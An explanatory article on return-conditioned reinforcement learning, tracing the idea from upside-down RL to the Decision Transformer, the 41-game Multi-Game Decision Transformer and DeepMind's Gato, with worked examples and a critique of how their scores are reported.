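# Generalist Return-Conditioned Agents Across Many Games and Tasks

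## What does it mean to ask an agent for a high score?

Return-conditioned reinforcement learning trains computer programs to act in video games, simulations and robots by giving them a target score as an input. During training, a neural network is given records of past play, along with the score each player went on to collect, and learns to predict what the player did next. After training, a user supplies a target score, and the same network tends to play skillfully if the target is high and clumsily if it is low. Two groups, in Switzerland and Berkeley, published the idea in the same month of 2019.

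The method has since become one route to a generalist agent. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines such an agent as one that performs diverse tasks across environments and adapts to new situations, with the objective of maximizing expected reward over all of them. In practice, engineers have mostly pursued the narrower goal of building one network, with one set of weights, that acts in many environments. Two systems from 2022 did this on a large scale. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer plays 41 Atari games and chooses actions based on a target score, while DeepMind's Gato learned hundreds of tasks by copying successful examples.

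### A small game

A simple cave game can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The player steers a figure along a path that forks just inside the entrance. Each branch has a coin worth one point, and both lead to the same chest, worth nine points. The right branch is shorter than the left. The game ends when the figure opens the chest or after a hundred moves, and nothing in it is random.

One play from entrance to stop is an episode. The reward is what the game pays after a single move, which here is nearly always zero. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode:

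R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

A player who will reach the chest has a return of 10 at the fork, 9 after picking up the coin and 0 once the chest is open. The return counts only rewards still to come, so nobody knows it for certain until the episode is over.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Based on what the agent has observed, it gives each possible action a probability, say 70% for right and 30% for left. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The agent plays, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, and these steps repeat until the return stops rising.

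A common way to do this is temporal-difference learning, which estimates how many more points the agent will earn from each situation. One move from the chest, the estimate settles at 9, because the next move earns 9 points. Two moves away, the next move earns nothing but leads to a situation worth 9, so that estimate also becomes 9. Repeated updates carry the chest's value back to the fork, where the policy can compare the branches. Basing each estimate on the next one is called bootstrapping, and it can make training unstable when a neural network learns this way from another policy's play. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, call this combination the "deadly triad".

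This problem is worse in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from recorded experience and doesn't act in the environment during training. Suppose the network wrongly rates a move that no player ever tried, such as digging at the cave wall, at 50 points. An agent that could play would dig, find nothing and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't test the move, so the error remains and a policy that favors the highest estimate will choose it. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) suggests that this is why earlier offline methods needed extra mechanisms to keep their estimates pessimistic or their policies close to the recorded moves.

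Behavior cloning avoids these problems by training a policy to copy recorded actions. If a player went left at a fork, the policy learns to predict "left" there. This is ordinary supervised learning, the kind used to train networks to label photographs, and it is comparatively stable. But the training includes no information about how good the actions were, so the policy copies bad players as faithfully as good ones.

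### From objective to input

Return conditioning keeps the training of behavior cloning and adds a column to the records. For every recorded move, the engineer works out the return that followed and writes it next to the observation. The network then learns

P(action | observation, return),

the probability that a player took this action, given what the player saw and how many points came afterwards. In ordinary reinforcement learning the return is the thing that training pushes up. Here it is a piece of data like the picture on the screen. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a swap of roles. A conventional action-value function takes a situation and an action and predicts the points to expect. Their "behavior function" takes a situation and a desired number of points and produces an action.

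This means that every episode is a good example of how to earn its own score. The player who wandered down the left branch until time ran out shows correctly how to score one point. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) builds on this observation, treating a poor episode as optimal supervision for matching its own reward. Training grades the network only on how well it predicts the recorded move, so it doesn't favor ten points over one. That preference comes from whoever chooses the records and sets the target return.

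During play, the user sets a target return of 10, and the network picks a move. When the figure collects the coin, the program subtracts one point from the target, so the network picks its next move with a target of 9. This continues until the episode ends.

### A hundred recorded episodes

Suppose the records contain a hundred episodes by players of mixed ability. Every player found the coin, but only some reached the chest in time.

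| First move | Ended with 1 point | Ended with 10 points | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Right | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Behavior cloning ignores the middle columns and goes right 40% of the time. A request for 10 points changes that, by Bayes' rule:

P(right | 10) = P(10 | right) × P(right) / P(10) = 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8

For a request of 1 point, the probability of turning right is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.23. With the same records, then, the figure goes right four times in five when the target is high and left more than three times in four when it is low. Counting gives the same answer more directly, since 24 of the 30 ten-point episodes began with a right turn. Srivastava and colleagues use this kind of ratio to define their function for small problems. Their commands also include a time limit, which can matter as much as the score. In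 their toy example, a command for one point in one step selects an action that earns one point immediately, while a command for one point in two steps selects an action that earns two points and then leads to a loss of one.

An agent that maximized its return would turn right every time, not 80% of the time, because episodes that began with a right turn averaged 6.4 points and those that began with a left turn averaged 1.9. The return-conditioned policy instead imitates the people who scored ten, including the six who took the long way round and hurried.

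Those habits can outweigh the difference in success rates. If 950 players in a thousand episodes went left and 50 went right, with the same success rates as before, 95 of the ten-point episodes would begin on the left and only 30 on the right. A request for ten points would then send the figure right just 24% of the time, although the right branch is six times as likely to yield ten points. The habit does no harm in this cave if the network is given the number of moves remaining and has learned the frequencies exactly. Every move it makes at a target of 10 is then one after which some player collected the rest of the points, so the figure always reaches the chest. This guarantee fails once chance decides part of the score.

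A table also has no entry for scores that nobody achieved, such as 6 or 20 points. In a real video game, most entries would be missing, because the same screen and the same return seldom occur together twice. The neural network replaces the table and fills these gaps by generalizing from similar cases. Much of the method's appeal rests on the hope that the network also generalizes sensibly to scores higher than any on record, which has to be tested by experiment.

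### From 2019 to 2021

The idea of turning reinforcement learning into repeated supervised learning is older than return conditioning. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces it to work by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton in 1997 and to the reward-weighted regression of Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal in 2007. Reward-weighted regression trains a policy to copy past actions, with more weight on those that earned more reward. The reward affects how strongly the policy learns from each example but is not an input to the policy, so a user can't ask the trained policy for a particular score.

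Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, made the desired reward an input to the network. The network receives commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time" and learns to follow them by treating whatever happened between two moments of past play as the successful execution of a command to make exactly that happen. Any two moments will do, so a run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million training examples. Schmidhuber also allowed for commands such as "more than this much reward" or "end in this particular place", so a user could ask for many things besides a specific score.

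The companion paper by Srivastava and colleagues turned the proposal into a working algorithm. It starts from random play, keeps the best episodes so far and trains the network on them. It then asks the agent for a return at or slightly above the average of the very best episodes, stores the new episodes and repeats. On a simulated moon landing, the agent did about as well as a standard value-based method and worse than another conventional algorithm. It beat both on a task set in the video game *Doom*. When the experimenters withheld all rewards until the last step of each episode, the conventional methods became unstable or very slow, or failed outright, while the upside-down agent kept much of its performance.

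They also tested whether the command affected the agent's behavior, since the network might have learned just one good way to play. For one trained moon-landing agent, they tried a range of target returns and averaged the results of 100 episodes at each. Requested and obtained returns correlated at about 0.98, even though the later stages of training had used mostly high-scoring episodes. Some other agents did not produce very low scores when given low targets. Feeding in the command alongside the observation gave very inconsistent results, so the team had to use network designs in which the command multiplies other signals, which makes it hard to ignore. Kumar and colleagues independently found the same solution.

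Kumar and colleagues compared two kinds of label: the return and the advantage, which is how much better an action is expected to do than the policy's average from the same situation. Over the hundred episodes in the table, the average return at the fork is 3.7 points, so turning right has an advantage of 2.7 and turning left has one of −1.8. Policies conditioned on advantage did substantially better than those conditioned on return on all four benchmark tasks. With a fixed set of records and no further play, the return-conditioned version did no better than plain behavior cloning. The better results with advantage were awkward for the simple form of the idea, because calculating an advantage requires an estimate of the average, and the researchers obtained theirs by temporal-difference learning, a method they had hoped to avoid. They also acknowledged that their method still performed worse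 than the best reinforcement learning of the time.

Chen and colleagues revived the use of the return as a label by changing the network. Their Decision Transformer uses the architecture behind language models. It reads an episode as a repeating sequence of return still to come, observation and action, and learns to predict the actions. It sees only recent history, 30 to 50 steps in the Atari experiments. Trained on 1% of an earlier game-playing agent's recorded experience, it scored 268 in *Breakout* (100 is a professional gamer's score), against 139 for behavior cloning. In *Qbert* it scored 15, while a strong temporal-difference method scored 104. Across nine simulated locomotion tests it averaged 74.7, against 63.9 for that method and 46.4 for cloning. Requested and obtained returns again rose together. In the game *Seaquest*, the team could get a higher score by requesting more than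 the best recorded episode had earned, though they say only that the model is "sometimes" capable of this.

It is debatable how much of that came from the transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later experiment by Emmons and colleagues, who replaced the transformer with a small, simple network given only the current state and the target return. It matched the Decision Transformer on most of the locomotion tests. On Atari, though, Chen and colleagues found that cutting the history to a single step lowered the *Pong* score from 106 to 2.5. They guess that the history helps the network identify which of many players it is imitating.

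### Getting expert play out of mixed records

Requesting a high return competes with two plainer ways of drawing skilled behavior from records of mixed quality.

An engineer can discard the poor episodes and clone the rest. In the cave, this means keeping the 30 episodes that ended with ten points. The cloned policy then goes right 80% of the time, the same rate that the request for 10 produced. The two approaches also perform similarly in practice when data is plentiful. Chen and colleagues cloned only the best tenth of the records in a set of simulated control tasks and got an average of 56.7, against 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. On the small Atari dataset, the best tenth was too little to learn from, and cloning it scored 2.5 in *Pong*, where the Decision Transformer scored 106. A beginner's episode still shows how the ball bounces, and the return-conditioned network can learn from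 that without copying the beginner's play. Filtering also requires a cut-off, and the only way to find the best one is to try several in the game. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* that optimality is usually a matter of degree, so any line between expert and non-expert play is somewhat arbitrary.

A demonstration prompt lets the user choose the behavior at the time of play. The user puts a recording of successful behavior in the model's context, such as the moves of a player who turned right and reached the chest, and the model continues in the same way. Gato uses this method. Unlike a target score alone, the recording shows both which task to do and how to do it, but someone must have a good recording of every task.

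A target return needs no recording at playing time, but the original records must include scores and the user must know what a high score is. Ten is obviously high in the cave. In an unfamiliar game, 400 might be excellent, very poor or impossible. Xu and Lee (2022) note in *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers* that earlier Decision Transformers relied on people to set a sensible range by hand for each task. Their slogan was "Don't Optimize for Return, Just Ask for Optimality", so the Multi-Game Decision Transformer itself estimates which returns are high but plausible.

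### Comparing scores across games

A claim that one network plays many games well needs a common scale, since a good score is 21 in *Pong* and many thousands elsewhere. The usual one is the human-normalized score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play is then 0% and a human reference player 100%. If random play in the cave averages 0.5 points and the reference player averages 8.5, an agent that averages 6.5 scores 75%. The scale has no upper limit, as the *Breakout* result shows. Descriptions of the human player vary. Chen and colleagues describe theirs as a professional gamer, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the typical Atari reference as an average human.

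Researchers must then combine dozens of such percentages into one number. If an agent scores 0, 10, 40, 60, 80, 120, 150 and 5,000% in eight games, the mean is 682.5%, nearly all of it from one game. Scores this extreme do occur. Agarwal and colleagues cite two agents that scored more than 50 times the human level in the game *James Bond*. The median is 70%, but it would not change if the agent scored zero in its three weakest games. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the interquartile mean, or IQM, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. In this example, the IQM is the average of 40, 60, 80 and 120, or 75%, and it would fall to 65% if the agent scored zero in its three weakest games.

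Strictly, they pool several independent training runs of every game before trimming. Lee and colleagues, who trained their largest model only once because of the cost, took the IQM across games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) still reports the IQM, but it can hide a generalist agent's failures. In the example, the agent's two worst games have no effect on the result, so an agent could play a quarter of its games very badly and still get a respectable IQM.

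### Generality and goals

Srivastava and colleagues say that this kind of agent succeeds by correctly following a large variety of commands, rather than by collecting the highest expected return as a conventional agent does. Following a command to score one point counts as much as following any other. If that is right, experiments can determine how many games and tasks a single network can learn to follow commands in, and how that number depends on data, network size and transfer.

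It is harder to say whether such a network ends up with goals of its own. The target is set from outside and can change between episodes, which seems to leave little room for a persistent goal, an outcome that the system pursues whatever anyone asks it to do. But the 2019 algorithms favored high scores during training. They kept the best episodes, or chose targets near the top of what the agent had already achieved, and trained again on the results. Some of that push toward higher scores might end up in the weights.

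## How does one network play 41 Atari games at a requested standard?

Lee and colleagues at Google Research trained the Multi-Game Decision Transformer on recordings of 41 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. The games use the same joystick but otherwise have little in common. In *Breakout* the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, in *Boxing* two figures trade punches, and in *Enduro* the player overtakes cars. The recordings ranged from near-random to skilled play, so the team needed a way to get only skilled play from the network, and they didn't want to look up a good score for every game. Their solution was to train the network to predict which scores are plausible and then shift that prediction upward.

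### From screen to tokens

A transformer learns to predict tokens in a sequence from the ones before them. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. To use a transformer for games, the team had to turn gameplay into a sequence of tokens.

Each moment of play becomes 39 tokens. The program shrinks the screen to a gray image 84 pixels on each side and cuts it into a six-by-six grid of patches. These 36 patches come first, and three more tokens follow:

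patch 1, …, patch 36, return, action, reward

The network takes in four such moments at a time, or 4 × 39 = 156 tokens. The agent acts once every four frames and the console draws about 60 frames a second, so this context covers roughly a quarter of a second. That is enough to show which way a ball is moving, but the network gets no information from earlier in the game. The original Decision Transformer's window was roughly ten times as long.

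All 41 games share one set of 18 joystick and button actions, and no token names the game, so the network must identify it from the picture alone. The team found that parts of the network focus on the player's figure in *Asterix* and on the ball and unbroken bricks in *Breakout* when choosing an action. They selected these examples by hand, so the examples illustrate this behavior but don't measure it.

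Scores also needed a common scale, so the program reduces every reward to −1, 0 or +1. A *Breakout* brick worth seven points then counts the same as a brick worth one. The return is roughly the number of scoring events still to come, minus any penalties, and the program sorts it into whole-number bins from −20 to 100. A target return of 30 therefore means about thirty further scoring events, however many points the game awards for them.

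The network learns to predict the return, the action and the reward, but not the next image, because generating images would take a larger model. It doesn't use its reward predictions to choose actions after training. Lee and colleagues included them because earlier work suggested that predicting rewards helps a network learn useful features of a game. Their main model has 200 million parameters, and training it took eight days on 64 of Google's specialized chips.

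### The recordings

The data came from Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), who trained the deep Q-network (DQN) on 60 Atari games for *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it five times on each game, for 50 million steps each time, and saved everything it did. DQN is a temporal-difference agent that learns one game at a time from the screen.

Lee and colleagues used two of the five runs for each of their 41 games, without filtering or balancing the data. This gave them 41 × 2 × 50 million = 4.1 billion steps, or almost 160 billion tokens. Each run starts with DQN playing more or less at random and covers every stage of its improvement, so the network learned from both novice and expert play. Xu and Lee put the dataset at about one billion "experiences". That would fit 4.1 billion steps cut into sequences of four, although Xu and Lee don't explain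 how they counted.

The single network played 41 games, although accounts differ on the number. The team began with 46 games in which DQN had done significantly better than random play. They trained the network on 41 and held back five (*Alien*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Pong*, *Space Invaders* and *Star Gunner*) to see how quickly it could learn a new game. Their abstract counts both groups when it describes one model that plays "up to 46" games. But they fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each of the five, so no single set of weights played all 46.

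The choice of games favors the method somewhat. Fourteen of the 60 games in the collection are missing because DQN had learned too little in them to supply good examples. One of these is *Montezuma's Revenge*, famous for how rarely it gives any reward. An agent that learns only from recordings has few good examples to learn from in that game, however well it uses them.

### Why the return comes after the picture

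The original Decision Transformer put the return before the observation, so a user had to supply a target return before the network could act. Chen and colleagues used 20 for *Pong*, about the highest return in their data, and 2,500 for *Qbert*, about five times the highest. They chose these targets by trying several multiples of the highest return.

Placing the return after the screen image in the sequence lets the network learn to predict the return as well. During training, the network assigns a probability to each possible return, given the current screen and the three previous timesteps, and the training procedure compares this prediction with the return the recorded player went on to collect. The resulting distribution, P(R | history), forecasts how well players in the recordings tended to do from similar positions. In Breakout, the forecast might cover a wide range of returns when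 the wall of bricks is intact, but most of the probability should fall on returns close to zero when the player has one life left and the ball is about to drop past the paddle.

The system's forecast of returns reflects the game on the screen, so nobody has to specify that 30 is a good return in one game and a poor one in another. But the forecast covers the whole mixture of players, including beginners, so an agent that drew its targets directly from it would play like that mixture.

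### Expert action inference

Lee and colleagues therefore tilt the forecast toward high returns before drawing a target. They justify the tilt with Bayes' rule:

P(R | expert, history) ∝ P(R | history) × P(expert | R, history)

The left side is the distribution of returns that an expert would get from this position. On the right, the first factor is the network's forecast, and the second is the probability that play is expert, given that it earns R. The team could have trained a second network to estimate this second factor. Instead they simply assumed that it grows exponentially with the return. Taking logarithms gives each return a score:

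log P(R | history) + κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

R_low and R_high are the ends of the return range, −20 and 100. The constant κ (kappa), set to 10 throughout, controls how strongly the system is biased toward high returns.

They adapted the idea from work on language models, where a program can steer the text by reweighting the probabilities of the next word. Chen and colleagues had also tried something similar on a toy problem. They trained a small transformer on random walks through a network of 20 points, had it generate its own target path lengths with a bias toward short ones, and got paths close to the shortest possible.

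At each step of play, the program does the following:

1. It gives the network the recent history, ending with the current screen, and reads off the forecast for all 121 returns.
2. It adds the bonus for high returns and converts the scores back into probabilities.
3. It draws one return at random from these probabilities.
4. It inserts that return into the sequence as the target and draws an action from the network's prediction, P(action | R, history).
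5. It sends the action to the game, adds the reward and the new screen to the history, and starts again.

Suppose the network assigns nonzero probability to only three returns from some position. The range is 120 points wide, so 20 extra points multiply the odds by e^(10 × 20/120), or about 5.3, and 40 extra points multiply them by about 28.

| Return | Forecast | Weight relative to 10 | Forecast × weight | Probability after the tilt |
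|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 5.3 | 1.85 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 28 | 1.40 | 0.36 |

The most common return in the recordings is now the least likely target, and the rare return of 50 is picked more than a third of the time. The forecast still affects the target, though. The system picks 30 more often than 50, even though 50 gets a much larger bonus, because 30 is seven times as common in the recordings.

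The target then affects the action. Suppose players who went on to score 10 moved left from this position 20% of the time, those who scored 30 did so 50% of the time, and those who scored 50 did so 90% of the time. A network that copied the recordings would move left 34% of the time. A network using the tilted targets would move left 60% of the time.

The formula in the main text omits the division by the range. Read literally, with κ at 10, it would multiply the odds by about 22,000 for every additional point, and the system would select 50 almost every time. The example above follows the pseudocode in the appendix, which includes the division.

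The program also discards unlikely options before drawing a return or an action, keeping only the top 85th percentile of the network's scores. As an alternative to the tilt, the team tried drawing 128 returns from a slightly flattened forecast and taking the highest. In the example, this would almost always produce a target of 50, a much greedier choice than the tilt makes, but they found the method worked about as well. The exact shape of the preference may not matter much on average, although it does matter in particular games.

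In the cave game, the user chose a target at the start and the program subtracted each reward from it. The Atari program instead draws a new target at every step. If the agent loses a life, the forecast falls, and so do the next targets. The team found that the program could also replace its earlier targets with new ones for all four moments in the context. A number in the playing program, κ, sets the preference for high scores, and changing it requires no retraining.

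In principle, a user could ask for any standard of play. With κ at zero, the system would imitate the mixture, and with κ at −10, the example's target would be 10 points about 90% of the time. Xu and Lee say that a Decision Transformer can achieve any return in the range it saw during training. But Lee and colleagues kept κ at 10 in all their experiments, so their 41-game results cover only requests for expert play. They didn't test whether the same network can play all these games at a convincing intermediate level.

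### How well it plays

The 200-million-parameter model had an interquartile mean score of 126% of the human reference level across the 41 games, compared with 101% for its training data. The team also trained a behavior-cloning version with the same architecture but no return tokens. By the team's count, the return-conditioned model outperformed this version in 31 games. Their table of average scores lists it ahead in 35, though some margins are negligible, such as 101.5 to 101.0 in *Amidar*. The return-conditioned model also did better than the other multi-game agents in their comparison.

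Some of the differences from cloning are large:

| Game | Return-conditioned | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 14,706 | 5,163 |
| *Breakout* | 291 | 186 |
| *Seaquest* | 5,174 | 1,176 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 126,019 | 123,350 |
| *Bank Heist* | 5 | 63 |
| *Double Dunk* | −10.6 | −1.5 |

The average of 126% overstates how well the agent plays the typical game. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, reran the released model on the 39 games that have a published human score and got a similar interquartile mean of 135%. But their game-by-game results show that the model reaches the human reference in only 17 of the 39 games, and its median score is 83%. It does worse than random play in five games, including *Video Pinball*, where its score of about −1,140% is the lowest and is excluded from the interquartile mean. The phrase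 "close-to-human performance" in the original abstract therefore describes the agent better than the 126% average does.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the agent could beat the best play in its training data. For each game, they compared the agent's three best episodes with the highest score in that data, and found significant improvements in a number of games. Comparing best with best is reasonable, but it shows only that the agent can occasionally exceed its examples.

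When the team trained a separate network for each game, the resulting specialist agents scored higher overall than the single network. Xu and Lee describe the same chart more favorably, calling the generalist "comparable to specialist agents". Lee and colleagues acknowledged the gap and said they weren't aiming for the mastery or efficiency of an agent built for one game.

### Do beginners' recordings help?

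To test whether the weaker episodes were useful, the team trained 40-million-parameter versions of both models on only the top 10% of episodes in each game, ranked by return.

Cloning improved with the filtered data, but the return-conditioned model did better when trained on all the data, and it then also beat the clone of the experts. Keeping all the data doesn't always help, since cloning the best tenth of the data had matched return conditioning on the simulated control tasks in the original Decision Transformer experiments.

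Lee and colleagues think that poor play is useful because it is more varied than good play and shows the consequences of bad decisions. That is plausible, but the filtered set was also much smaller, so training on the full set may have worked better partly because it had more data. Training on a random tenth of the episodes would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### One training run and an easier test

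The 126% comes from the largest model's only training run, and runs that differ only in their random starting weights can score differently. The team trained the 40-million-parameter version five times, and its interquartile mean averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the larger model varies by a similar amount, luck is unlikely to account for all of its 25-point lead over the data.

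A difference in the test conditions is harder to dismiss. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi made the recordings with "sticky actions", which gave the game a 25% chance at each step of ignoring DQN's choice and repeating its previous action. Researchers add this randomness because Atari games are otherwise deterministic, and an agent can do well by memorizing a winning sequence of moves. Lee and colleagues switched sticky actions off when they tested their agent, to reduce the variation between trials, so it had more reliable controls than the player it learned from. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a widely used software framework for such experiments, reports that sticky actions typically lower scores, though not in every game.

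The effect of sticky actions depends on the kind of agent. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) compared several agents with and without them. The Brute, which exploits the games' determinism, fell from 6,909 to 308 in *Asterix*. DQN fell from 3,501 to 3,123 in the same game and from 4,687 to 4,552 in *Beam Rider*, losses of 11% and 3%. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer is probably more like DQN. It reacts to the last quarter of a second and samples its actions at random, so it can hardly be replaying a memorized game. Losses as small as DQN's would narrow its lead over the recordings without removing it. But this is a guess from two games and a different agent, and Lee and colleagues give no scores with sticky actions on. Later work, including *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), adopted the same mismatched protocol.

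### One tilt for every game

The system needs no target return for each game, but it uses the same return range and the same κ for all of them, even though their returns differ widely. In histograms from Lee, Nachum and colleagues, recorded episodes of *Gravitar* earn between about 0 and 6 points after the program has simplified the rewards. The best recorded return gets only e^(6/12), or 1.65, times the weight of the worst, so the tilt barely distinguishes them. In *Crazy Climber*, the totals run from about 200 to 1,000, far above the top bin of 100, so for most of an episode the label can't separate good play from excellent play.

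That may be why requesting expert play raised the score in *Crazy Climber* just 2% above cloning. It can't fully explain why the games differ, because totals in *Atlantis* are also far above 100, yet the return-conditioned model averaged about 3.1 million points there, compared with 4,238 for cloning.

Tatematsu and Wachi found a related problem in the two games they plotted. The tilted distribution could select targets between 60 and 100, although no recorded episode had earned that much. In the worked example, suppose the network mistakenly gives a probability of 0.001 to a return of 90, which the game can't produce. The tilt multiplies its weight by nearly 800 relative to a return of 10, so the impossible target comes up about 17% of the time unless the percentile cut removes it first. The network then has to choose an action for a combination of screen and return that wasn't in its training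 data.

Their remedy leaves the network unchanged and replaces the exponential assumption with counts from the recordings. They label the last 10% of a DQN run as expert and, for each return in each game, calculate the share of episodes with that return that were expert. In *Amidar*, these shares are closer to a bell curve than to an exponential. They also compare the network's forecast with the recorded frequencies over the first 20 steps of play. If the two disagree, the program gives the recorded frequencies more weight.

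With both changes, the same weights scored 173% instead of 135%. The counts alone raised the score to 161%, and the forecast correction alone raised it to 137%. Scores rose by more than 10% in 14 games and fell by more than 10% in four. *Krull* went from 102% to 635%, and *Frostbite* dropped from 50% to 19%.

The network could therefore use much of what it had learned only when it was given the right target. The improved program is less general, since it needs a table for each game and must know which game it is playing. The five games in which the original system did worse than random play were still below that level with better targets, including *Video Pinball* at about −1,130%.

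## How does Gato know which of 604 tasks to do?

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer can tell from the screen which game it is playing, so its target return only has to set how well it should play. DeepMind's Gato, introduced in May 2022, learned only from good play, but it can't always tell which task it faces because many of its tasks look alike. In 45 of them, a simulated robot arm might have to open a drawer, press a button or push an object, and the network gets the same kinds of sensor readings each time. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by showing the network a recording of the task before it starts to act.

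The count of 604 tasks seems to combine 596 control tasks with eight collections of text and images. The control tasks include Atari games, simulated walking bodies, 254 levels of a first-person 3D world called DM Lab, and a real robot arm that stacks blocks. One network with one set of weights handles them all. It also captions pictures and holds simple conversations, though its replies are often superficial or wrong.

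### From torques to tokens

Gato is a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, about six times as many as the largest Multi-Game Decision Transformer. Reed and colleagues limited its size so that it could control a robot in real time. A program first turns every kind of data into tokens:

- Text becomes word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000.
- An image becomes a row of patches, each 16 pixels on a side.
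- A button press becomes a whole number from 0 to 1,023.
- A joint torque becomes one of 1,024 equal bins between −1 and 1, numbered from 32,000 upward to keep them apart from the text.

A torque of 0.3, for example, falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665. Sensor readings can be much larger than 1, so the program first compresses them:

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100|x| + 1) / log(25,601)

This turns a reading of 1 into 0.45 and a reading of 10 into 0.68, which leaves more of the bins for small readings.

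For each moment of play, the program writes down the observation tokens, a separator and the action tokens, and then moves on to the next moment. The sequence has no place for a return. During training, the network reads stretches of 1,024 tokens, but only some of its predictions count:

loss = −Σ m_i · log P(token_i | earlier tokens)

The mask m_i is 1 for text and recorded actions and 0 for everything else. The network therefore learns to predict a player's action from an image without having to predict the next image. To play, it generates an action one token at a time. The program converts the tokens back into a button press or a set of torques, and the environment supplies a new observation.

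### A filter in place of a target

Gato's main model is trained by behavior cloning and takes no target return. This separates it from decision transformers, which Reed and colleagues count among the designs closest to Gato's. Gato plays well because of how its training recordings were chosen.

Most of the recordings come from reinforcement learning agents that were still improving, so they include poor play. Reed and colleagues kept only episodes whose return was at least 80% of the expert return for the task. To find the expert return, they averaged each agent's returns over a sliding window of up to 1,000 episodes and took the highest average, which prevents one lucky episode from determining the threshold.

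The filter seems to have removed most of the Atari data, whereas Lee and colleagues kept all of theirs. Gato's team recorded about 20,000 episodes per game, but their training data summary lists 63,400 episodes for 51 games, or about 1,240 each. If that is what remained after filtering, about 94% of the recordings went unused.

Filtering also means that users cannot control how well Gato plays. Gato has no input that specifies the quality of play, and it was trained on little mediocre play. Its tendency to play well is built into its weights, whereas in the Multi-Game Decision Transformer that tendency depends on a number in the program that runs the model during play.

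Reed and colleagues made an exception when they fine-tuned Gato to stack blocks of new shapes. To match the set-up of an earlier robot study, they stopped restricting the data to successful stacks and conditioned the network on each episode's normalized return. The fine-tuned network equaled the expert after 10 episodes of data and exceeded it after 100 or 1,000. They didn't compare the two schemes, so the return label may have contributed little to these results.

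### A recording as the instruction

In some domains, such as Atari, the observation already identifies the task. BabyAI, a set of grid-world puzzles, also includes a written instruction. For the rest, the team used recordings of the task rather than identification numbers, much as people put worked examples in a language model's prompt.

In training, a quarter of the sequences begin with a prompt taken from an episode of the same agent doing the same task. Half of these prompts come from the end of the episode, and the rest come from random points in it. The end of a block-stacking episode shows the finished stack, which the network can learn to treat as the goal. The other three quarters of the sequences have no prompt, so the network also learns to work out the task from its observations.

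At test time, the user supplies a successful demonstration, and Gato by default takes the first 1,024 tokens as its prompt. In a long task, the prompt therefore shows how the work begins but not the finished result. The prompt also fills the whole context, so new observations soon push it out, although a memory added for testing carries some information forward. Reed and colleagues hoped that the prompt would also reduce "self-delusion", in which an agent treats its own mistaken actions as evidence about which task it is doing.

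Gato controlled the real robot without a demonstration, because its context was too short to hold one. The robot needed 20 commands a second, and the team cut the context length to one to get close to that speed. The lack of a demonstration probably did little harm, since all the robot data in Gato's main training showed the same task, stacking a red block on a blue one.

### How well it does the tasks it knows

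Gato scored more than half as well as the expert in over 450 of the 604 tasks. On this scale, random play is 0% and the agent that produced the recordings is 100%. The count flatters Gato somewhat, because the 254 DM Lab levels make up over 40% of the control tasks and are among its best. The averages by domain vary widely:

| Domain | Tasks | Average score (% of expert) |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI puzzles | 46 | 93.2 |
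| DM Lab levels | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World robot arm | 45 | 87.0 |
| Simulated bodies, from joint readings | 30 | 63.6 |
| Procgen video games | 16 | 60.8 |
| Atari | 51 | 30.9 |
| Simulated bodies, from images | 28 | 26.3 |

Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games and scored more than twice the human level in 11. Its average score was still only 30.9% of the expert agents' scores, because those agents played many of the games far better than people do. A version trained only on Atari did better. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer reached human level in a similar share of games, 17 of 39, but it learned from a much weaker player, so these results can't show which method is better.

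On the real robot, Gato stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as reliably as a policy trained only for stacking. With one set of shapes, Gato succeeded 50.5% of the time and the stacking policy 39.3%. With another set, the success rates were 24.5% for Gato and 23% for the stacking policy.

### Is the recording necessary?

Reed and colleagues didn't report how well Gato performs familiar tasks without a demonstration. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) offers indirect evidence. Its open model, JAT, imitates expert agents on 157 control tasks and learns from text and images, but it receives neither a prompt nor a target return. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues left out the target because the user would have to supply a desired return at every step.

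JAT encodes each observation as a single token, so its context covers 256 steps of play. The JAT paper gives this as 19 times Gato's span in Atari, which implies about 13 steps for Gato. Along with each observation, JAT also receives the reward it has just earned, rather than a target return to achieve. If a robot arm closes a drawer and earns nothing, that is a hint to the network that closing drawers is not the task.

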